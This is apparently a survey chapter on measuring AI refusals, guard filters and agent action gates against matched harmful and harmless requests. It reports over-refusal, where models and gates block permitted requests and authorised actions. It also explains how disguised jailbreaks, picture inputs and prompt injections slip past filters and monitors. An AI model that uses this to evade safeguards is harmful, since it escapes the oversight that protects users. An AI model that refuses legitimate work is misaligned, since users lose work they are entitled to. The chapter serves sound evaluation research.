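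Results like these go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the original run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the prompts that models should refuse had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 15. All four models answered almost the same share of harmless prompts as before. Gemini had therefore become better at telling the two groups of prompts apart, not just more likely to refuse.

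### When the harmless request sounds worse

The tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* separate alarming words from danger more sharply than those in *RefusalBench* do. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks based on published research, which often mention pathogens or toxins, and 46 "red-team" tasks that hide a hazard in an attached file. One red-team task asks for help producing "the protein in the FASTA file" (a standard sequence file), and only someone who analyses the sequence would find that the protein is a toxin. A filter that reacted to the word "toxin" would wrongly allow this request and wrongly block the cobra-toxin request, which names its toxin openly.

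Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which gives a negative J if one treats the routine tasks as harmless. However, the researchers don't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, and they say that no single refusal profile is correct for every setting.

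Across the 16 combinations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't show that, because the two rates would also rise and fall together if the systems differed mainly in how readily they refuse anything. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, because those tasks contained more alarming words even though they were less dangerous.

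At least one newer model does better. LatchBio, which helped to write the benchmark, reports that Grok 4.6 is the only model it has tested that both refuses more than half of the red-team tasks and answers more than half of the routine ones. A model that refused everything or answered everything could not do both. These results guarantee only that J is above zero, but LatchBio also describes Grok answering requests to neutralise a toxin and refusing requests to redesign one. Matched items should test this kind of distinction.

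### The same requests in disguise

Attackers often disguise a harmful request so that the model can still read it but its safety training no longer triggers a refusal. Tests of these attacks usually send only disguised harmful requests and report how many the model refused. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added harmless requests to the test. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and sent them to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received every request both in plain text and in a disguise that changes the characters but not the meaning. As is common in such attacks, a short template stated that the text was encoded.

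The table shows the share of requests refused and the harm gap, which is Youden's J computed on refusals.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: harmless | Disguised: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | +0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | +0.81 | 91% | 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | +0.79 | 93% | 48% | +0.45 |
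| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | +0.37 | 91% | 63% | +0.28 |

Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but in a test with only harmful requests, the rise in its refusal rate from 92% to 99% would have looked like an improvement. The four models refused 91% to 99% of the disguised harmful requests, too narrow a range to rank them reliably, but 30% to 99% of the disguised harmless ones.

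Harmless requests in plain text would not have been an adequate control for disguised harmful ones. Subtracting Llama's 10% refusal rate on plain harmless requests from its 99% rate on disguised harmful ones gives a gap of +0.89, which is larger than its real gap in either condition. The same mismatched calculation gives +0.90 for Mistral, +0.80 for Qwen and +0.77 for Tülu. It ranks Mistral and Llama highest, although they have the two smallest gaps on disguised text.

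Mistral's gap fell by only 0.09, which could be chance. But its readiness to refuse rose so much that J is a poor measure of the change. Under the equal-variance model, its d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.0. The 2.0 is a rough estimate because it depends on a single refusal among 100 plain harmless requests.

**The template and the disguise can have separate effects.** Zhang and colleagues also put the same template around plain text, so the text was labelled as encoded when it wasn't. Comparing this condition with the plain requests shows the effect of the template, and comparing it with the disguised requests shows the effect of the changed characters. They ran all three conditions together, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

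| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: template only | Harmless refused: template and disguise | Gap: plain | Gap: template only | Gap: template and disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

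With no characters changed, the announcement alone removed most of Llama's gap and made it refuse 83% of readable, harmless requests. The announcement had little effect on Qwen, but changing the characters narrowed its gap from +0.80 to +0.55. Without the template-only condition, an evaluator would have attributed both models' smaller gaps to the disguise.

The harmless requests also made it possible to see an improvement that was not visible from the harmful requests alone. Tülu 3's developers released versions from successive stages of its training. Between the earliest version and the finished model, refusal of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. Refusal of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the gap between the two refusal rates rose from +0.20 to +0.46, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.14 to 0.38. The gap on plain requests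 grew by about the same amount, so the difference between plain and disguised text remained.

The study is limited because it compares the four models mainly on one disguise, the models are small, and Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds and disguises using the same 200 requests on which they report results. Llama refuses nearly 100% of disguised requests, so its decisions no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. We can't tell from these refusal rates whether Llama can no longer recognise harm in disguised text or still recognises it but refuses both kinds of request.

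A second disguise gave a different result for Llama, which refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Mistral refused everything under that disguise because it couldn't read the text. An evaluator who finds equal refusal rates should therefore check that the model can read the items.

### Sending controls by the same route

The must-pass controls need the same format, channel and transformation as the harmful items. If the harmful requests arrive as pictures, the harmless ones should too. If an attack adds a role-play script or announces an encoding, the controls need the same script or announcement. The topic and the type of task should match as well, because a filter may pass general biology questions and still block all enzyme design requests.

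This takes little extra work, since a program that disguises harmful requests can also disguise harmless ones, but researchers rarely do it. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the text of a request. Only one reported how often the model treated harmless requests as unsafe after the same transformation.

Refusing all disguised text may be good policy if few honest users disguise their messages, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. But the 99% would then show that Llama refuses text in this disguise, not that it recognises harm in it, and an evaluation that reports only results for harmful requests can't distinguish the two. The policy also wouldn't justify refusing 83% of harmless plain-text requests because of an introductory sentence.

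The difference helps predict how a filter will handle new attacks. A filter that recognises harm beneath one disguise may also recognise it beneath another, which can't be expected of a filter that has only learned to block one format. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests in the main disguise and 59% in the second, so an operator who relies on blocking disguised text has to test each disguise separately.

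## Finding out which component refused

When a chatbot has a guard classifier in front of it, the guard can block a request, or it can pass the request on and the model can decline to answer. The user gets a refusal either way, and most evaluations attribute every refusal to the guard. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests show whether the whole system refuses the harmful ones more often, but a well-trained model could produce that difference without the guard.

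### Counting the filter's own blocks

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of refusal using only replies they had already stored. A blocked request always gets the same fixed refusal text, so a program can count the replies that match it exactly. A language model acting as a judge then decides which of the other replies are refusals. No request counts twice, because the model never receives a blocked one. The match has to be exact, since a search for similar wording would also pick up some of the model's own refusals. The result is

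filter's share = blocks ÷ (blocks + model's refusals)

The researchers put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. The ranges cover both models, and those for disguised requests also cover two types of disguise.

| What WildGuard could read | WildGuard's blocks | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in a picture | 0 | 36–91 | 0% |
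| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last condition, in which WildGuard reads the original request, can't occur in real use because an attacker sends only the disguised version. It can easily occur in a test, where the software has both versions. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard read the original requests and 25% to 48% of the time when it read the disguised ones. Anyone who saw only the 1% figure would wrongly conclude that WildGuard recognizes disguised attacks.

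Zhang and colleagues looked for the same hazard in other people's code and found that a widely used benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's version side by side, without marking which one a filter should receive. They found no published results inflated by this.

The trap can also make a defence look like a detector when it isn't one. ECSO, another defence in the study, has the model check its own draft answer for harm and write a new answer if it finds any. With access to the original requests, ECSO appeared to cut attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points. With only the disguised requests, it cut attack success by 3 points, which could be chance.

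To find which step was responsible, the researchers gave the original request to one step at a time on two other models. Giving it to the harm check made no significant difference. Giving it to the step that writes the new answer cut attack success by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other, but only for one of the two disguises. Most of that apparent gain came from giving the model a plainly worded request, which it presumably refused, rather than from better detection.

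### Comparing with the filter switched off

The filter's share of refusals does not show what would have happened without the filter. Suppose a model alone refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests. With a filter in front of the model, the filter blocks 90 requests, including 80 that the model would have refused, and the model refuses five of the ten that get through. The filter accounts for 90 of the 95 refusals, or about 95%, but it has added only ten to the 85 the model would have made alone.

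WildGuard blocked all 100 plain-text requests with both models, so it accounted for every refusal. Without it, 5% of attacks succeeded on one model and 45% on the other, so the same blocks prevented nine times as many successful attacks on the second model. When the requests used one type of disguise, WildGuard's 28 blocks reduced successful attacks only from 57 to 48, so most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway.

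A run without the filter is just as necessary for harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless request got no answer, whichever component was responsible. The table gives six of their results on 100 harmless requests, with the difference from the result for the model alone.

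| Safeguard | False refusals | Added to the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 0 points |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 0 points |
| Guard model | 26% | 18 points |
| Cautious system prompt | 39% | 31 points |
| All seven together | 83% | 75 points |

Vicuna refuses 8% of the harmless requests by itself, and neither of the first two filters blocked any. An ordinary report would still attribute a false-refusal rate of 8% to each filter. On 400 requests from OR-Bench, the false-refusal rate was 16% with either filter and 16% with none.

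The same mistake can flatter a filter. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 attack prompts through the filter for improbable text, it blocked none of them and returned the model's own reply every time. About 26% of the attacks failed, exactly as many as without the filter. (The filter isn't useless. It blocked every one of 100 prompts that ended in a nonsensical string of characters, another common kind of attack.)

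Block counts alone would miss the effect of the system prompt, which never blocks anything itself but made the model refuse 31 more of every 100 harmless requests. Safeguards can also interact. The full set refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. An evaluator therefore has to test the filter by itself and also compare the complete system with and without it.

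Small differences in such a comparison may be noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts under the same settings, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and 6.3% of the replies still changed. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 configurations on different days and found that attack success varied by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. It helps to run both versions on the same items at about the same time, and to repeat the unfiltered run to measure how much the results vary without any filter.

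Some products can provide the filter's verdict and the model's own reply in a single run. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode in which the filter reports what it finds but takes no action. The model then receives every request, so an evaluator can see which flagged requests the model refuses on its own.

### A constant answer in one channel

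WildGuard's 0% share came from requests sent as pictures, which WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 can't receive. Zhang and colleagues compared these two guards with GuardReasoner-VL, which can read pictures. The table gives how many requests out of 100 were blocked in each channel. The "hard" harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious.

| Guard | Channel | Harmful | Hard harmless | Ordinary harmless |
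|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

With ordinary harmless requests as the comparison, WildGuard's J is 0.87 for text and exactly zero for pictures. WildGuard detects harmful text well but doesn't screen pictures, so averaging the two scores would wrongly make it look like a mediocre detector. Training it on more harmful examples wouldn't help with pictures. GuardReasoner-VL blocked only 11 of the ordinary harmless pictures, so it doesn't simply block every picture.

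InternVL3, one of the two open-weight models, refused 91 harmful pictures itself, which hid the fact that its guard was disconnected. With GuardReasoner-VL in front of it, the system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. Pixtral refuses less by itself, and 60% of the picture attacks on it succeeded with no guard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

A constant answer doesn't prove that the inputs never arrived, since a filter could receive every picture and pass them all. Zhang and colleagues knew the reason because their own software removed the picture before calling the guard. An evaluator testing a commercial filter has to rely on the filter's logs. Amazon's filter can return a record that includes the model's own output and the filter's assessments of the input and output, according to AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*.

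However, a log entry may show only that a filter ran. The text-only guards received the placeholder sentence in place of each picture, and a log would have shown 100 completed checks. The log needs to record what the filter read, or at least a digital fingerprint of it. If 100 different requests all produce the same fingerprint, the filter did not receive their actual contents.

### Filters that belong to the provider

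Companies that sell access to a model often run their own filter on it, so switching off one filter may leave another in place. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's filter returned an empty reply to between 82% and 93% of the prompts in one kind of attack. Attack success was already zero before the researchers added any defence, so no defence could lower it. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

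Provider filters were responsible for most of the refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Wintermute and colleagues report that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine biology tasks sent to GPT-5.5 and that the model itself refused another 4%. Only about 60% of the tasks reached the model, so it refused roughly 7% of those it received. We can't tell from these runs how it would have responded to the rest.

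Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, handle provider blocks well by scoring them as refusals, because the user gets no information, and also reporting how many there were. They sent 480 adversarial biology prompts to each of five systems. GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed information in reply to 21.5% of the prompts, a figure that describes the product, including provider blocks. Its provider blocked 93 prompts, and leaving those out raises the figure to about 27%, which describes the model's behaviour on the prompts that reached it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, instead combines provider blocks and refusal phrases in a single rate.

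Providers signal blocks in different ways. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that its interface marks a block with the stop reason "refusal". Part of the answer may already have reached the user by then, so a judge that reads only the text could mistake the fragment for a complete short answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that two other providers rejected ordinary encyclopedia articles with an error code. An evaluator could easily discard such errors as technical failures.

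One of those two filters was also inconsistent. It passed a request twice, then blocked the same request ten times in a row. To find the passages that triggered blocks, the researchers treated a single block as conclusive but required three passes in a row before accepting a pass. That rule is sensible for a search, but using it to measure a filter's block rate would exaggerate the rate.

A provider's filter can block most of a test even when the test has nothing to do with safety. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 600 attempts, and the provider's filter blocked 585. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would rank a very capable model near the bottom.

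### Twelve faults in one test

All these calculations depend on counting refusals correctly. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the study of disguised requests, Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults in their own methods. Some concern a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. No refusal rates for the same requests in plain text | inflates safety |
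| 2. No harmless requests | inflates safety |
| 3. The harm judge flagged ordinary helpful answers | understates safety |
| 4. The refusal judge counted echoed text as refusal | inflates safety |
| 5. Harmful requests were longer than harmless ones | a probe could go by length |
| 6. The team took statistical significance as enough | a probe looked informative |
| 7. Software stored "not measured" as "no" | inflates safety |
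| 8. Strict matching missed disguised text that models had read | inflates safety |
| 9. A probe's test items were also its training items | a probe looked accurate |
| 10. Nobody ran a required check on one set of results | inflates safety |
| 11. No test of whether models could read the disguised harmless requests | a gap in the evidence |
| 12. Item-by-item verdicts survived for only one condition of three | wider error margins |

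Six of the twelve faults made the models look safer than the evidence justified. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and people don't look for bugs when the result is good. Twelve faults in one project can't show how common such errors are, but the argument is plausible.

The harm judge was supposed to recognise successful attacks, but it reported one in 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests. On harmful requests, its attack-success rate was within a percentage point of one minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting answers, harmful or not, so the researchers withdrew every attack-success figure. Even judges that work better can differ in strictness. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, four judges scored the same replies and agreed on which condition was safer, but the attack-success rates they reported differed by a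 factor of two to four.

**The judge counted echoed text as refusal.** Models often respond to a disguised request by repeating it. The researchers gave the refusal judge 1,500 replies that contained only the disguised text, and it called every one a refusal. The fault was in the definition of refusal, because the judge's instructions told it to count mere repetition. Two other language models labelled a sample. One model's labels implied that 49% of the judged refusals were echoes or irrelevant replies, and the other's implied 63%. An echo does no harm, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised the request as harmful.

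To check whether echoes had distorted a result, the researchers recalculated the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests with echoes excluded. For the main disguise, Llama's gap changed by only 0.002, so echoing did not explain its near-total refusal of both kinds of request. But when the researchers finally applied this check to the nine results on Tülu 3's training stages, four failed.

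**Missing grades should be recorded as a separate category.** Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether attacks had succeeded, and it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting these as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Wintermute and colleagues counted runs with no usable result (509 of 5,136) as not blocked. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models recognise harmful jokes, scored blocked or empty outputs as "harmful". That affected well under 1% of the samples, but under the same rule a model that never replied would appear to catch every harmful joke.

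An empty reply often has nothing to do with safety. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments, identified 3,696 provider refusals by their stop reason and counted 90 empty or failed replies separately. In 86 of those, the model had reached its output length limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that wrongly reported a refusal as an empty response and resent the request.

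### Known answers for the judge

A refusal judge is a classifier, so it needs its own must-flag and must-pass items. The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I cannot". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked by hand the 67 replies that one such judge had flagged and found that 63 were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. This check covered only flagged replies, so it doesn't show how many refusals the judge missed.

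To check their language-model judge, Zhang and colleagues had two models from other companies label 200 replies, some that the judge had called refusals and some that it had not. Measured against those labels, the judge was wrong about 4% to 5% of the time, both when it called a reply a refusal and when it did not. But the two models used the judge's own definition of refusal, so their agreement could not show that the definition was sound. One of them also declined to label 27 of the replies, mostly ones about harmful requests.

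Human labelling can reveal errors that a second model shares with the first. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts and found 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Most of these replies were difficult for the grader, so the error rate for typical replies is probably lower. On replies where the grader's five votes were split, the human and the grader agreed no more often than expected by chance.

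An evaluator can catch most of these faults before the main test with a small set of known cases.

| Known case | Correct result | Fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | refusal | the judge misses refusals |
| A full answer that contains "I cannot" | answer | the judge matches phrases |
| The request repeated back | echo | the judge counts echoes as refusals or answers |
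| An empty reply or an error | missing, with the cause | the software turns gaps into verdicts |
| A helpful answer to a harmless question | no harm | the harm judge detects helpfulness |
| A harmful request sent by the test's own route | the full request in the filter's log | the filter never received it |
| The same requests with the filter off | the model's own refusals, and no filter blocks | another filter is still active, or the count includes model refusals |

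If the judge made no errors on 60 examples of one kind, that would show, by the rule for controls given earlier, that its error rate on that kind is below about 5%. The examples should include every disguise and channel in the main test. A judge that makes no errors on plain text may not have been tested on any echoes, which can make up half of the responses it labels as refusals when the text is disguised.

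## Trials of action gates with permitted and forbidden actions

A guard classifier can usually recognise a request for nerve-agent instructions from the words alone, but an action gate often can't judge an action from its content alone. A bank transfer to Alice is legitimate if the account holder asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a stranger's email, yet the agent may propose the same transfer in both cases. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing, in which an engineer reads a stored password to repair a failing program and an attacker reads it to break into other systems. The two commands can be identical.

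The must-pass control for a gate is an authorised action, ideally the same action that is forbidden in the other half of the test. The evaluator also has to check that the agent can complete the whole task. A gate can let the agent look up an invoice and then block the authorised payment, which leaves the user no better off than if it had blocked the lookup.

### Pairs that differ in permission

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for teams of AI agents that share information. Each unit pairs a forbidden use of protected data with an authorised use that the task requires. Some pairs run the same scenario twice, once under a policy that forbids the action and once under one that allows it. Other pairs put two pieces of the same kind of data into one run, under a policy that lets the agent send only one.

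Each pair gets two marks and a joint score:

- D = 1 if the forbidden use executes, otherwise 0
- A = 1 if the authorised use completes, otherwise 0
- C = (1 − D) × A

C is 1 only if the forbidden use fails and the authorised use completes. It is 0 for a gate that blocks everything, because A is 0, and for a gate that passes everything, because D is 1.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a deterministic gate must return the same output for the same input. If two runs differ only in the permission and the gate doesn't receive it, C is 0 however good the gate's rules are. No gate can pass a test that supplies only the commands, without the policy or the user's instructions.

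The order of calculation matters too. Suppose a gate blocks every payment and passes every email, and the test has five pairs about payments and five about emails.

| | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each email pair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Putting the averages into the formula gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. This is above zero even though the gate never both stopped a forbidden payment and completed an authorised email in the same pair. C therefore has to be calculated for each pair before averaging.

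C cannot replace Youden's J. If every action the gate passes also completes, C is the share of pairs in which the gate blocked only the forbidden action, and J is C minus the share in which it blocked only the authorised one. A gate that blocks half of all actions at random would therefore average 0.25 on C and zero on J. The difference is smaller for good gates. If 5% of forbidden uses execute and 95% of authorised ones complete, C must lie between 0.90 and 0.95. Reporting how many pairs had each combination of D and A lets readers calculate both measures.

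### Blocking by kind of content

In the main experiment, an agent drafted a message that had to include one protected value and leave out another of the same kind. Attacking models tried to get the forbidden value into the message disguised as a project name or a reference number, and revised their attempts for up to 24 rounds. The table gives the results for the two attacks, with 576 runs of each.

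| Type of review | Forbidden value withheld | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| By kind of content | 88.5% and 87.8% | 0 and 0 |
| By specific value and its permission | 97.2% and 97.9% | 96.5% and 97.0% |
| The same, plus software that deletes the forbidden value | 100% and 100% | 99.5% and 99.7% |

Review by kind of content has a fairly good result in the middle column, but it never achieved both goals because it couldn't distinguish the value that had to be sent from the one that had to be withheld.

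An easier must-pass control would have hidden this failure. When each scenario contained only one protected value, review by kind of content disclosed nothing in 288 runs, and the authorised use completed 99.7% of the time. When scenarios included a second value of the same kind with the opposite permission, review by kind of content succeeded in none of 288 runs, while review tied to the specific value succeeded in 282.

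The final version disclosed no exact copy of the value in 2,304 runs, across both attacks and two limits on the number of rounds. A paraphrase or an encoded version would not have counted as disclosure. The runs also used only 32 scenarios, and if each scenario is counted once, the data are compatible with disclosure in up to about 9% of scenarios.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split a protected record among several messages so that no single message contained all of it. A gate that checked each message separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses, while a gate that checked the messages together let through none. Both gates let through 459 of 480 authorised uses, so the second gate was better at recognising forbidden uses, not simply stricter.

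When the agents wrote the messages, the results were much less informative. The better gate again stopped every forbidden use, but the weaker one let through only three of 60. The agents completed the authorised use in only 15 of 60 cases, mostly because they failed to reassemble the data or finish the task. A low value of A can reflect the agent's limits as well as the gate's, so the authorised actions also need to be run without the gate.

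Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gate responds to real authority or to a claim of authority. In some runs they changed the trusted policy, and in others they planted an untrusted message claiming that the action had approval. Changing the policy from "deny" to "allow" raised the share of actions executed by 88 percentage points. The false claim raised it by at most 1.6 points, which could be chance. The policy result shows that the gate wasn't simply blocking everything, because then the share would not have risen in either case.

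General task scores are a poor substitute for A. In 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's action 21 times without a gate and never with one. With the gate, the benchmark's count of completed tasks rose from 9 to 21, but the number of scenarios in which the agent made the exact legitimate call that the task prescribed stayed at five. In one scenario, the agent created the right calendar entry both with and without the gate, but without it the agent also forwarded a private email, and the benchmark marked the whole task as failed.

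### Blocks during legitimate tasks

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two gates at a simulated shop's help desk, where an AI agent serves customers played by a language model. In the attack episodes, the customer invents a story to get something the shop's policy forbids, such as a refund issued as a new gift card to an unapproved email address. In the matching legitimate episodes, the customer wants something the policy allows, such as a replacement gift card the shop has already approved. The agent may need the same software tool for both, so a gate can't simply ban it.

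One gate, Tool-Guard, runs fixed checks on the details of a proposed action and the shop's records. The other, Policy-Guard, is a language model that also reads the conversation and works through a checklist. Each gate monitored six agents, for a total of 1,242 legitimate episodes.

| In legitimate episodes | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one block | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
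| Blocked calls that the task did not authorise | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised calls blocked, then passed later | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised calls blocked and never passed | 0 | 147 |

All 32 of Tool-Guard's blocks were justified. An agent can make a mistake while serving an honest customer, for example by issuing store credit when the policy requires a refund to the original card, and a gate should stop it. An evaluator who counted every block in a legitimate episode as false would have charged Tool-Guard with a 2.6% error rate for doing its job. (The episodes are variations on 23 hand-written tasks, so the zero in the last row is less certain than 1,242 episodes would suggest.)

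Of the 374 calls that Policy-Guard blocked, 175 were authorised calls that it held until the agent completed a further step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Another 147 were authorised calls that it never let through. In one episode, the shop had approved a refund and the customer had confirmed it, but Policy-Guard required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim. It blocked the refund three times, and the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human.

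The 147 calls include repeated attempts of this sort and come from 101 episodes. One can therefore put Policy-Guard's rate of false blocks at several different levels:

- 24.7%, the share of legitimate episodes with any block
- 8.1%, the share in which an authorised call never got through
- 6.7 points, the rise in failed legitimate episodes, from 91 without a gate to 174

The 8.1% best measures the gate's errors, since it leaves out justified blocks and short delays. The 6.7 points measure the effect on customers, because some of those episodes would have failed anyway.

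Policy-Guard blocked more than Tool-Guard but gave only slightly more protection. The agents took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of attack episodes without a gate, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also calculate a paired score, which weights each attack the agent explicitly refuses by the share of matching legitimate tasks it completes. The average score rose from 54.7% without a gate to 63.3% with Tool-Guard, but only to 56.8% with Policy-Guard.

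Tool-Guard, however, can't read the conversation. If a customer has mentioned losing access to an email account, the agent shouldn't send a password-reset link there, but Tool-Guard allows it because the address still matches the shop's records. Its C is always 0 on pairs that differ only in what the customer said.

### Judging an action by what influenced it

Some gates check for signs that outside text, where prompt injections usually appear, has influenced an action. One method removes each source from the model's context in turn and measures how much support the proposed action loses.

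Legitimate tasks also depend on outside text. A user may ask an agent to pay Alice and leave it to look up her account number in a banking tool. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 matched cases, keeping the action and the user's permission the same and changing only whether a necessary detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. With both language models used for scoring, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

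The table shows that the score still contains some information about authorisation. It compares a reference threshold of zero with thresholds at which the gate flagged no authorised action.

| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 62.5% | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama, no false flags | 0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| Gemma, zero | 72.9% | 91.7% | 0.19 |
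| Gemma, no false flags | 0% | 37.5% | 0.38 |

Avoiding all false flags meant missing 75.0% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. These figures are probably optimistic, because Ahad and colleagues set the thresholds using the same cases.

Adding a language model's judgement helped in some conditions. AgentWatcher, a gate that reasons about the text that influenced an action, flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only four of 24 authorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the share of useful work completed from 60% to 28%.

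A third gate, AttriGuard, shows why an evaluator has to count final decisions. It works out what the agent would do if outside text had less influence on it. A proposed action that matches exactly passes automatically, and one that doesn't may go to a second check.

| AttriGuard | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Blocked by the second check | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |
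| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47%) | 87 of 240 (36%) |

The second check discriminated to some extent, with a J of 0.19. But more than half the unauthorised actions never reached it, and the J of the whole gate was −0.11. The 95% interval for the whole gate runs from −0.36 to +0.15, so the gate may not be worse than chance, but the test gives no evidence that it is better.

AttriGuard did better in live runs, partly because an agent can continue after a block. Ahad and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks with outside text that contradicted the user. The unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to two, and the authorised outcome rose from 38 to 47, though that rise could be chance. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent went on to complete the authorised one. In all nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the result.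 A test of isolated actions would have recorded the blocks but not what happened after them.

The live runs also exposed a software fault. After certain blocks, AttriGuard skipped its usual check on the agent's next actions, so 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked. Any review of the logs should therefore include the actions that follow a block.

### Asking a person about everything

Many gates can escalate an action to a person. A gate that escalates every action discriminates no better than one that blocks every action. If nobody is available to answer, the agent stops at its first action. If somebody is available, that person makes every decision and the gate only adds an interruption.

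Yang's gate has four verdicts: allow, warn, review and block. "Warn" lets the action run with a caution, and "review" holds it for a person or a stronger automatic check. The gate is designed never to block a benign action outright, and Yang reports no such block in a replay of 45,000 actions. This is sensible because a mistaken review usually does less damage than a mistaken block. But a gate that sent all 45,000 actions to review would also have zero outright blocks, so we can't tell from this result how often people have to step in. AgentTrust evidently doesn't flag everything, because its false-positive rate on another set of 630 actions was 2.1%.

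Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, measured the burden of approval by counting how often several rules would have required it in recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their gate requires approval unless an action changes nothing or the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. It also requires approval before an agent that has read data sends anything to an unapproved destination. The last row of the table adds a dummy gate that requires approval for every action.

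| The gate asks about | Harmful actions held for approval | Requests in 1,209 benign runs | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 0.90 |
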